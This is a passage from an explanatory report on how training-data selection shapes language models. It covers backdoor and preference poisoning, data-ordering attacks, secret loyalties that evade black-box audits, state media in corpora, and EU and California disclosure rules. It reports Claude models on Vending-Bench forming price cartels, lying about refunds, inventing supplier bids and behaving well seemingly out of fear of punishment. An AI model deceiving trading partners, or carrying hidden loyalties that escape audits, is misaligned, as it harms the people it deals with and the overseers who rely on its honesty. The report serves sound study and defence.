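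### How much survives later training

A pretrained model goes through post-training before anyone uses it, and a backdoor that disappears at that stage does no harm to users. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and they state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack. They continued pretraining the German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier data. With only three mixtures to compare, they drew no conclusion about which kind of mixture makes the backdoor last longest.

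The older evidence is mixed. According to Souly and colleagues, *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* found that a gibberish backdoor survived both fine-tuning on good responses and preference training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. The largest of those models were trained on relatively little text for their size. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, found that backdoors were more likely to survive safety training in larger models, but those backdoors were not planted during pretraining.

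Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for planted preferences. They pretrained models of five sizes, fine-tuned them on ordinary chat and safety examples that contained no poison, and compared each with a clean model of the same size. They used three pairs of rivals, with 20 test pairs for each, and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the statement that favored the planted side. With poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, the results were:

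| Parameters | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | +20.1 points | +5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | +19.6 points | +4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | +20.7 points | +0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 points | +2.6 points | 14% |

The fall from 40% to under 15% is large, but the last two rows are too close to zero for the difference between them to mean much. The trend is also less consistent at lower doses. With a hundredth as much poison, the initial shift was smaller, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept about a fifth of it. Part of the drop could also come from a change in the test, because the researchers used the format of the planted text before post-training and a chat format afterwards.

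Post-training may affect backdoors and preferences differently. Ordinary training conversations never contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to respond differently to it. A preference can affect the model's answers in any conversation about the subject, so post-training, which changes how the model answers in general, may change the preference too. If this is right, post-training is worst at removing the attacks that rewriting is best at removing, and vice versa. No published experiment has yet put both kinds of poison through a full commercial pipeline, with filtering, rewriting and months of post-training.

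### Changing only the order

In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov and colleagues considered an attacker who controls the order in which a model reads its training examples but can't add, remove or edit any. They found that such an attacker could slow training, undo what the model had already learned, or plant a backdoor.

This is possible because a training algorithm updates the parameters after each small batch of data, and every update starts from where the last one ended. Suppose A and B are two batches, g_A and g_B are their gradients, H_A and H_B are their Hessians, and η is the step size. Reading A before B leads to different parameters than reading B before A, and the difference is approximately

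η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The effect of document order adds up over many documents, as the model that predicts how much of an apple tree to prune illustrates. In this example, the model's answer starts at 20%, and each document moves it a tenth of the way toward the figure the document recommends. With one manual page (10%) and one forum post (30%), reversing the order changes the final answer by 0.2 percentage points. With ten of each, the model ends at 24.2% if all the forum posts come last and at 15.8% if all the manual pages do.

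Developers normally shuffle their data, so such differences largely cancel. The attacker instead chooses an order in which ordinary examples together push the parameters in the direction that a poisoned example would. In logit-linear selection, many slight pushes from genuine examples similarly add up to a preference for elephants.

Shumailov and colleagues worked with image and text models far smaller than current language models, and an outsider could hardly carry out the attack, because it requires control of the training run. But data order has also mattered at larger scale. In the experiment by Li, Zhang and colleagues, a model's success at school mathematics depended heavily on whether it was trained on the mathematics first or last. To detect this kind of tampering, an investigator would need a log of the training order as well as a complete and accurate copy of the data.

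### Insiders, intruders and secret loyalties

An employee with access to the training data, or an intruder using that employee's account, does not have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) list four groups that might tamper with a leading developer's model: states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. They distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

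Sabotage is relatively easy to notice because the model does worse on tests. Banerjee and Aarne consider a general political slant the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can usually detect it. Backdoors are harder to find and already feasible. Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about secret loyalties, although they wrote in June 2026 that models were not yet capable of the most sophisticated kind, in which a model schemes for its principal without any trigger.

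The position paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (ICML, 2026) calls a model secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. The actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive of the company that built the model. Customers and regulators can object if a company openly instructs its model to favor someone, but not if they don't know about the loyalty, so the paper argues that technical researchers have to find ways to detect it.

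The paper bases its claim that the threat is serious partly on two findings. Researchers have already trained simple secret loyalties into models with public weights, and xAI's deployed model Grok 4 systematically consulted Elon Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The Grok 4 case is weak evidence of tampering, and xAI described the behavior as unintended. It does suggest that a favored person can influence a widely used model without anyone announcing it.

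The claim that the threat is addressable depends on advantages that defenders may have, such as knowing roughly what to look for. Almost any phrase could be the trigger of a backdoor, but only a limited number of states, companies and powerful people could plausibly be the principal. The online essay *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests building a set of tests for each likely principal, but concedes that every such test would take a lot of work. Checking for favoritism requires testing the model in many situations and comparing how it treats the principal with how it treats everyone else, whereas a suspected trigger can be checked with one prompt.

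A list of principals also helps only if the evaluator is willing to test for loyalty to each of them. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, points out that every institution now positioned to evaluate leading models for the US government belongs to the executive branch. These evaluators have good reasons to look for loyalty to a foreign state or an AI company, but no incentive to look for loyalty to the executive branch. The same problem could arise inside a company if the auditors report to the executive who tampered with the model.

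A second possible advantage is that, according to the essay, a loyalty probably takes substantially more poisoned examples than a simple backdoor, which would give filters more chances to catch some of them. To plant a backdoor, an attacker only has to teach the model to respond to one phrase in one way. A loyal model has to recognize when it could help its principal, decide whether acting is worth the risk, and choose an action that nobody specified in training.

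A commenter on the essay strongly disagreed. The commenter argued that language models have already learned who the major governments and organisations are, what they want, and how a person with a hidden allegiance behaves, because their training data describes many such people. An attacker would then only have to connect this knowledge to a new role, and a small dataset might be enough. The essay's author agreed that the model would not need to learn these facts, but replied that knowing how a loyal agent behaves is different from consistently acting as one in unfamiliar situations. The author said it was still an open empirical question how much harder the second is.

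Emergent misalignment somewhat supports the commenter, since it shows that narrow training data can change a model's behavior broadly. But those changes were erratic, and an attacker would want a model that reliably serves one principal and otherwise behaves normally. Datasets that pass on a preference through apparently unrelated text challenge the filtering argument more directly. So far they have mostly transmitted simple likes and dislikes or a general change of character, and it isn't known whether they could transmit a strategy.

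Defenders may also benefit from acting after the attacker. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned text before the developer inspects the data and the finished model. This is a good argument about strangers on the web, but a weaker one about insiders, who may know exactly which filters and audits the company uses and can test their changes against them in advance.

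Much then depends on whether the company can later find out what went into the model. The research organisation behind Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes three levels of protection:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nobody can secretly replace the deployed model | Yes | Yes | No |
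| Tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage under Plan A and attackers to be in a much better position under Plan B. Under Plan C, an attacker doesn't need to poison any data, since swapping the audited model for another would probably be easier. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that the leading companies were at the Plan C level.

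Auditing the finished model may not be enough alone. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), audits limited to models' outputs generally failed to detect narrow loyalties that researchers had planted.

A record of the training documents alone would not show changes to the selection rule or to the documents' weights or order. Some developers train their models to follow a set of written principles, and the essay on secret loyalties notes that an attacker who edited those principles might need little or no poisoned data. A tamper-proof record would have to cover all of these, along with who changed each one and when, and it would have to be readable by someone without the power to make such changes.

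## What real corpora and deployed models show

Outsiders can count what a public corpus contains or question a finished chatbot, but the claim that such content shaped the chatbot's answers is much stronger when an experiment has tested that link.

### Whose writing stays in the corpus

Google built C4, a corpus of English web text, for its T5 language model, and dropped every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the removed pages in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. The filter had excluded 42% of the documents that were most likely in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of those in White-aligned English. Less than a third of the removed documents they sampled were mainly sexual, and others dealt with medicine, science or law.

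This is evidence that the word list caused the changes in the corpus, because anyone can rerun it and see which pages it removes. The rates by dialect are less certain because a statistical model assigned the dialects. Dodge and colleagues did not train models with and without the removed pages, so they did not measure how the list affected a model's behavior.

A quality classifier can favor some writers even when no one has listed which writers to prefer. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the kind of classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3 and applied it to articles from American high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. The scores did not correspond to other measures of quality, such as factual reliability or literary prizes. The classifier's only input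 is the text, so the higher scores must come from subjects or styles that are more common at those schools.

Neither set of figures applies to a current pipeline. For Olmo 3, Ai2 checks only web addresses against its word list, and it trained its quality classifier on explanations and chats, not on the books, Wikipedia articles and popular links that OpenAI used.

Site owners can also change whose writing a model learns from. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb and its multilingual version, FineWeb-2, for pages from state media, meaning outlets that a government owns, runs or heavily influences. The researchers matched pages against the web addresses of outlets in the State Media Monitor database and found 118 million articles. The database also rates editorial control, so they could separate controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT, from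 independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

| English FineWeb | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State media, share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | 39% | 93% |
| Controlled outlets, share of all pages | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent broadcasters, share of all pages | 0.22% | 0.01% |

The rise from 39% to 93% came mainly from a drop of about 94% in independent broadcasters' share of all pages, while the controlled outlets' share rose only slightly. The sharpest change came after mid-2024. Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers asking crawlers not to collect their pages, because the number of pages from independent outlets fell several-fold and the number from controlled outlets changed far less. This explanation is plausible, but checking each site's robots.txt file over time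 would test it better. If it is right, broadcasters that wanted to protect their work also left the remaining state media text more one-sided.

The result depends somewhat on the ratings used. Li and colleagues applied the database's 2025 ratings to every year. In 2025, the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, which includes Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.

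State media make up a larger share of the corpus in languages with little other text. They supply 17.8% of FineWeb-2's pages in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian, and more than half of those pages come from state-controlled outlets. Their share in Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7%, but all of those pages come from independent broadcasters. These counts cover the pages left after filtering and don't measure whether a model trained on them would repeat a government's views.

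### Chinese state media and what models say about China

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, examined that question in six connected studies, which they published in Nature. They began with CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus with 189.5 million documents in Chinese. They compared these with news articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted and with articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. According to the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, they counted the five-word sequences in each document and calculated the similarity of two documents as

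similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the two lists of counts. A document matched if it scored at least 0.2 against any article in either collection. Two texts of equal length reach that score if they share a fifth of their sequences and no sequence occurs twice, so a match can be a partial copy.

About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The share was much higher among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, peaking at 24% for keywords about the party's plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee.

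The team points out that 1.64% is about 41 times the share of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The comparison favors the state media figure, which includes copies anywhere on the web, while the Wikipedia figure includes only pages on Wikipedia's own site. Counting copies may also explain much of the difference from the audit by Li and colleagues, who found that state media supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages. They searched a different corpus and counted only pages on the outlets' own sites. In Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026), Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, describes how the same phrasing moves through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary information. A list of the websites in a corpus could therefore miss most of the state media text.

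Waight and colleagues couldn't search commercial corpora in this way, so they tested commercial models for memorised text. Given the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models produced the second half 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they did for phrases from general web text. This is good evidence that the training data contained the phrases, but it doesn't show which sites they came from or how much weight they had.

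In the next study, an experiment, the team continued the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one of three kinds of text: scripted news, other news from state-controlled media, or general text from CulturaX. They then compared its answers about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics with those of a model that had no additional pretraining. After only 6,400 documents of scripted news, the further-trained model gave the more favorable answer in nearly 80% of comparisons when prompted in Chinese, compared with the 50% expected if the training had no effect.

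*How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that all three kinds of text made the answers more favorable. Scripted news had the strongest effect. The extra effect of scripting is therefore the gap between scripted news and general text, which is smaller than the 30 points above chance. The general text may also have raised the scores, because it includes some state media and many people who write in Chinese do so under censorship. The effect also spread to prompts in other languages, most strongly those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

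This experiment establishes that scripted news can cause more favorable answers, but not how large the effect is in a commercial model. The team trained on scripted news alone, at the end of training, whereas a web corpus mixes it with other text. The experiments with mathematics showed that text that comes last can have a much larger effect.

Commercial models describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English, as would be expected if they had learned from Chinese state media. In a blinded comparison, nine annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favorable 75.3% of the time. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked chatbots, and for prompts about Russia and North Korea. Waight and colleagues then compared 37 countries that are each home to most of the world's speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models described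 the government more favorably in the local language than in English, while answers in the two languages differed little where the press was free.

These audits dated from 2023 and 2024, so Messing (2026), a member of the team, repeated several of them on current models. Every model was still more favorable to China's leaders and institutions when answering in Chinese. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers in the local language was −0.89. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases, but the same was true for general web text, so the increase probably reflects the models' size more than any change in the data.

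A correlation between countries can have many causes, because countries with a controlled press also differ from others in wealth, in the amount of text online and in how openly people write. A gap between two languages could also come from post-training, because developers may have fewer safety examples in Chinese. However, the findings are much stronger together than separately. State media text is in public corpora, commercial models have memorised some of it, and adding it to a model's training moved the answers in the expected direction. I think this makes a good case that state media is one cause of the language gap, though the size of its contribution is still unknown.

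Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the researchers suspect the pattern across countries results from how developers train models, not from direct manipulation. They worry that governments will exploit this route deliberately now that they have a reason to.

### The dispute about the Pravda network

Some people think AI training data has already been manipulated. The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers, so several researchers suspect they are really meant for AI systems. Critics call this "LLM grooming", the mass publication of text so that language models will train on it or find it through search.

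In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots with 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33% of their answers, and seven of the ten linked to Pravda articles. Later that year, McKenzie Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, wrote that propaganda outlets were often trying to get false claims into AI models, according to Hendrix.

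Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*. They put their own questions to four chatbots, and only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation. About 8% referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the claim was unverified or disputed. They attribute such answers to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If a user asks about a rumor that no serious newspaper has covered, a search may return only the sites that spread it.

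The two tests produced such different results partly because they used different questions. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts presupposed the claim or asked the chatbot to write an article about it. Its 33% figure therefore reflects unfavorable conditions. The other test's lower figures are probably closer to what ordinary users see, but it covered only four chatbots and a short list of questions, which is too few to be sure.

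The two explanations are also compatible. A propagandist could look for subjects with few reliable sources and deliberately publish on them. Alyukov and colleagues' results count against the view that the network has broadly corrupted chatbots, but they can't rule out that it intended to. If data voids are the main problem, newspapers and fact-checkers could help by publishing on neglected rumors, and chatbots could decline to answer when they find only poor sources.

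Neither test shows that a model was trained on the Pravda sites. When a chatbot uses live search, it sends a query to a search engine, and software adds text from the returned pages to the prompt. The model then writes an answer with links to some of those pages. Its parameters don't change, so a chatbot can cite an article from this morning even if its training ended a year ago. It can also repeat something it learned in training without any link.

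Later citation counts have the same limit. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, found that 18% of four chatbots' answers to questions about the war in Ukraine cited Russian state-attributed sources. That category is much wider than the Pravda network, so the figure doesn't show a rise from the earlier 8%.

In October 2026, Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, studied citations on a larger scale, using data from seven AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. For five of them, the questions came from Google's "People Also Ask" feature. Carragher found that AI systems preferentially cite a country's state-controlled media when users ask in that country's language. The language gap that Waight and colleagues found could have arisen the same way if the models they tested had been searching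 the web. Their further-pretraining experiment is important because it changed only the training data.

Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media as search results for questions about territorial disputes. The models' answers shifted toward that country's claims, most strongly when the articles were in English, which state media outlets write for foreigners. Search results alone can therefore bias a model's answers, even if nobody has manipulated its training data.

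A researcher could test whether the Pravda sites affect training by turning search off and asking a model about claims that appeared only on those sites, or by testing for memorised phrases as Waight and colleagues did. Mass publication may influence training less than search, because a pipeline that removes duplicates would keep one copy of an article that appeared on a hundred sites, although translations would survive as separate documents. A developer can block a site from search results within hours, but has no equally quick way to remove what a model has already learned.

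### The business training behind Claude Opus 4.7

Developers can see their own training runs but rarely publish what they learn from them. One exception is Anthropic's *System Card* (May 2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a document on the model's testing and safety. It stated that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", so Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

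The statement explains a difference on Vending-Bench 2, a test by Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, keep the machine stocked and set prices. Its score is the final bank balance. The effort setting controls how much the model reasons.

| Effort setting | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
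| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |

Opus 4.8 was more honest in business than Opus 4.7, but less competent. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that recent Claude models had formed price cartels, lied about paying refunds and used their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. In tests of Opus 4.8, the company found only price-fixing, and less of it. But Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

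One would expect a model to lose these skills without training on business and adversaries, but they don't account for the whole loss. At the Max setting, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7. Its working memory filled up faster, and the software had to condense it more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot important details as a result. The smaller loss at the High setting is probably a better guide to the effect of removing the training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

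Removing the training may also have done harm that the benchmark doesn't measure. Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Anthropic reports that its additional safeguards close the gap in practice, and it doesn't attribute the gap to the removed training. But practice against adversarial agents could plausibly have helped the model resist these attacks, so I wouldn't rule out a connection.

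On the benefit side, Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. The improvement can't all be due to the removed training, since Anthropic also trains its models for honesty in other ways. Good behavior on Vending-Bench is also ambiguous. Andon Labs found that the model often knew it was in a simulation, and that when it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to do so more from fear of punishment than on principle.

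Anthropic is better placed than anyone else to identify the cause, and it gave up performance on a public benchmark, so it was presumably fairly confident. But it published its conclusion without the evidence. Readers don't know how large the training component was, or whether Anthropic trained two otherwise identical models with and without it. Ye and colleagues describe the component as a dataset, while Anthropic refers to "training environments", which suggests tasks with rewards. If the component did consist of such tasks, even a complete list of the texts that Opus 4.7 trained on might not have included it.

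In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5, which followed Opus 4.8, as a step back toward the earlier behavior. Claude Opus 5 then reached a record average of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation while inventing bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to improve business skills without the dishonesty. The later results are consistent with a failed first attempt at this training, but also with stronger models finding dishonest strategies by themselves.

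### Why outsiders can rarely identify the cause

A user sees only the output of the whole product. That output depends partly on the model's training, but a company can also add a system prompt, live search and a separate filter that blocks certain answers. An outsider can try to remove these additions one at a time.

| Possible cause | Test | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Live search | Ask with search turned off | Some products don't allow it |
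| System prompt | Use the developer's programming interface, without the chatbot's usual prompt | The developer may add hidden instructions there too |
| Output filter | Run the model on one's own computer | Requires published weights |
| Post-training | Compare the pretrained model with the finished one | Few commercial developers publish both |
| Pretraining data | Test for memorised text, or train a similar model on the suspected source | Memorised text may have little effect, and a similar model may react differently |

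In an invented example, a chatbot recommends one airline in 60% of its answers, in 45% with search off, and in 40% with the system prompt removed as well. Removing search lowers the rate by 15 points and removing the prompt lowers it by another 5, but if the prompt tells the model to prefer certain search results, the size of each drop depends on which the researcher removes first. The remaining 40% isn't necessarily a bias, because the airline may fly the most routes. Measuring the training data's contribution would require retraining the model on other data and comparing its recommendations.

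*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases a model inherits from society's texts from restrictions a government orders companies to impose. Chinese rules require developers to restrict politically sensitive content. A developer could comply by filtering the pretraining data, training the model to refuse, or blocking its answers afterwards, and a user might get the same refusal in each case.

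In a test on Taiwan's sovereignty, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a DeepSeek model had a bias of 40 percentage points, the largest of any model tested, and that its answers were worse in English than in Chinese. One would expect the opposite if the model had merely absorbed the views in its Chinese text. The paper suggests that the developer may have deliberately trained the model to promote Beijing's position to foreigners, but calls this speculative and can't exclude other explanations. For example, a dataset of English conversations written by another model could have had the same effect without anyone intending it.

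Outsiders would have faced the same difficulty with Opus 4.7. They could see that the model lied about refunds in a game where the goal was to make money, and they might reasonably have blamed the goal, the prompt, or the many stories about ruthless businesspeople in any large corpus. They would not have considered the business training as a cause until Anthropic mentioned it.

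## What developers are asked to document

Anthropic voluntarily disclosed the business training behind Opus 4.7. Researchers have proposed standard formats for recording what went into a dataset and why, and the EU and California now require some of this documentation.

### Formats for describing a dataset

In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed Datasheets for Datasets, named after the datasheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Under the proposal, a dataset's creators answer a long list of questions about it. Five of the seven groups of questions relate to how they chose the data, and the other two cover distribution and maintenance.

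| Part of the datasheet | What it records about the choice of data |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who created the dataset, for what purpose and with whose money |
| Composition | Whether it contains everything available or a sample of a larger set |
| Collection | The method of sampling, including any probabilities, and the dates |
| Preprocessing | What the creators removed or changed, and whether they kept the raw data |
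| Uses | Which tasks the dataset suits, and which it doesn't |

The question about sampling comes closest to covering the weights and cutoffs that researchers varied in the pretraining data experiments. But the answers are free text, so a creator can complete the question with "we kept high-quality pages" or by stating that a classifier ranked the pages and the bottom 40% of each topic were removed.

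Outsiders can write a datasheet later if the data is public. Jack Bandy and Nicholas Vincent did so in 2021 for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published books used to train several early language models. They found thousands of duplicates, but only BookCorpus's creators could say whether they had left them in on purpose.

Data Cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022, are structured summaries of datasets for readers with different levels of expertise. Creators answer questions ranging from a general overview to individual decisions, and should also explain the reasons for those decisions. Croissant, which the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, is a format for describing a dataset's files, fields and license in a fixed vocabulary that search engines and training programs can read. An extension covers collection and preprocessing. A Croissant file can also hold a checksum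 for each data file, a short code computed from the file's contents that no longer matches if someone alters the file later. The checksum can't detect changes made before the creators compute it.

All of these formats describe a dataset, but the weights and order of the data are chosen for each training run. Two developers could train on the same sources, one giving Wikipedia a weight of 3% and the other 0.04%, and their datasheets would be identical. The formats are also voluntary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) credits academics who called for "nutrition facts" for AI with helping to bring about the laws that make documentation mandatory.

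### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. They must follow a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. That template, the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), covers every stage from pretraining to post-training, but not text that a chatbot only retrieves while answering.

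| Field | What the provider has to state |
|---|---|
| 1.1–1.2 Identification | The provider, the model versions, any model they build on, and the date of release in the EU |
| 1.3 Size and content | For text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more; also types of content, languages and latest collection date |
| 2.1 Public datasets | Names and links for the large ones, a general description of the others |
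| 2.2 Private datasets | For licensed data, only that a license exists and the type of media; for other data, names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| 2.3 The provider's own crawling | Names, purposes and behavior of the crawlers, the period, the kinds of sites, and a list of the largest domains |
| 2.4 User data | Whether chats or other products supplied data, and which products |
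| 2.5 Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| 2.6 Other sources | A description, for example of digitized books or human-labelled data |
| 3.1 Copyright | How the provider respects site owners' and authors' refusals |
| 3.2 Illegal content | A general description of how the provider avoids or removes it |

The size ranges are so broad that the middle one covers both the 300 billion tokens GPT-3 trained on and the roughly 5.9 trillion Ai2 prepared for Olmo 3.

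Very little of the template concerns selection. A provider that used only part of a large public dataset has to indicate "the general approach to selecting those parts". Field 3.2 covers only filters against illegal content and expressly excludes selection meant to make the model more capable. Under the notice, providers don't have to disclose the exact mix of their sources. The Commission explains that it wanted to protect trade secrets, including precisely how providers curate data.

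The thresholds for naming a source are based on its size, regardless of how heavily it is weighted in training. A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type. The mathematical web pages in Olmo 3 made up about 0.4% of the pool and, counting repetition, 2.56% of the mixture, but the model was trained on them 4.5 times on average. Because both shares are below 3%, a commercial provider with the same data could include these pages in its general description of smaller datasets without naming them.

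A provider that does its own crawling has to list the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content it scraped. If its crawler collected text from two million domains, the list would have 200,000 names, with no figures beside them. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. A developer that trained its model five times on a friendly newspaper's articles would publish the same list as one that trained on them once, and a small newspaper might not appear on either list. The list also wouldn't reveal that a developer had blocked its critics' websites, because sites that were too small or had kept the crawler out would be missing too.

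The domain list also has a large gap, because it covers only crawling by the provider or on its behalf. The template classes Common Crawl's collections as public datasets, so a provider that took all its web text from Common Crawl would need to supply a link and a sentence or two on its general approach to selection. For Olmo 3, that description would have to summarize a pipeline in which about one in eighty crawled documents contributed to the mixture. The notice recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

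Naming the model that generated synthetic data is useful because, in the experiments with number lists, a trait passed most reliably between models with the same starting point. But providers don't have to publish the system prompt, which created the trait in those experiments. The field also excludes AI models that only clean or enrich data, and would probably exclude a model that scores existing examples so that a developer can pick some of them, as in logit-linear selection.

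The summary's purpose helps explain these omissions. Under the Act, it is meant to help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise their rights, and it should be comprehensive but not "technically detailed". A publisher that finds its domain on the list has a reason to ask questions or consult a lawyer. The notice also mentions researchers who study a model's risks and companies that want to assess the diversity of its data. A list without weights is much less useful to them, because the same sources can produce quite different models when weighted differently.

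The dates depend on when a model reached the EU market:

- For a model released since 2 August 2025, the provider has to publish the summary by the day of release.
- For an older model, it has until 2 August 2027. If it can't recover some of the information, or only at disproportionate cost, it may leave a gap but has to explain it.
- If a provider trains a released model on more data, it has to update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

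Under the notice, the AI Office was to start supervising and enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

### What EU authorities can see

A separate duty in Article 53(1)(a) covers data selection in much more detail. Providers must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI of the Act. For training data, this includes its type and origin, the cleaning and filtering methods, the number of data points, "how the data was obtained and selected", and measures to detect unsuitable sources and biases. Providers must also document their key design choices in training and the rationale and assumptions behind them.

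This file is not public. Providers give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, and those bodies must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version that covers the type and origin of the data and how it was curated.

Annex XI of the EU AI Act doesn't mention mixture weights or filter thresholds. One could argue that it covers them anyway, because providers can't explain how they selected data without them and the mixture is a key design choice. But a provider could answer in general terms, and the AI Office would then have to use its power to request additional information. The main uncertainty is how much detail the Office will expect.

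The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping the technical documentation, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They still have to publish the summary. For many models that anyone, including outside researchers, can download and modify, the Act therefore requires only the less informative of the two documents.

### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 became law in September 2024 and took effect on 1 January 2026. According to its text, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces, developers of generative AI have to post documentation of their training data on their own websites. It has to include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics:

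1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
3. The number of data points, for which a general range is enough
4. The types of data points, meaning the labels or, without labels, the general characteristics
5. Whether the data includes anything under copyright, trademark or patent, or is entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
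7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose
10. The period of collection, and whether it is continuing
11. The dates when the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

The law covers systems, free or paid, that have been released since 1 January 2022 and are available to Californians. Developers must also post documentation before each substantial modification, including retraining or fine-tuning that materially changes how the system works. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft in the national airspace, and systems developed for national security, military or defense purposes and available only to a federal entity.

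Lawyers and researchers disagree about who counts as a developer. Shen and colleagues write that late amendments limited the duty to a system's original developer. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) concludes that companies that fine-tune models may also have to comply. The wording of the law favors the second reading, because the enacted definition includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a system for public use.

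Only the second and ninth topics concern the developer's choices. A developer could cover the ninth by writing that it removed duplicates and low-quality pages to improve the model, without saying what it counted as low quality. The bill was originally stricter. Shen and colleagues report that legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed ranges for the number of data points after industry groups objected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) shows that the bill still applied to AI systems in general in June 2024, but legislators later narrowed it to generative AI.

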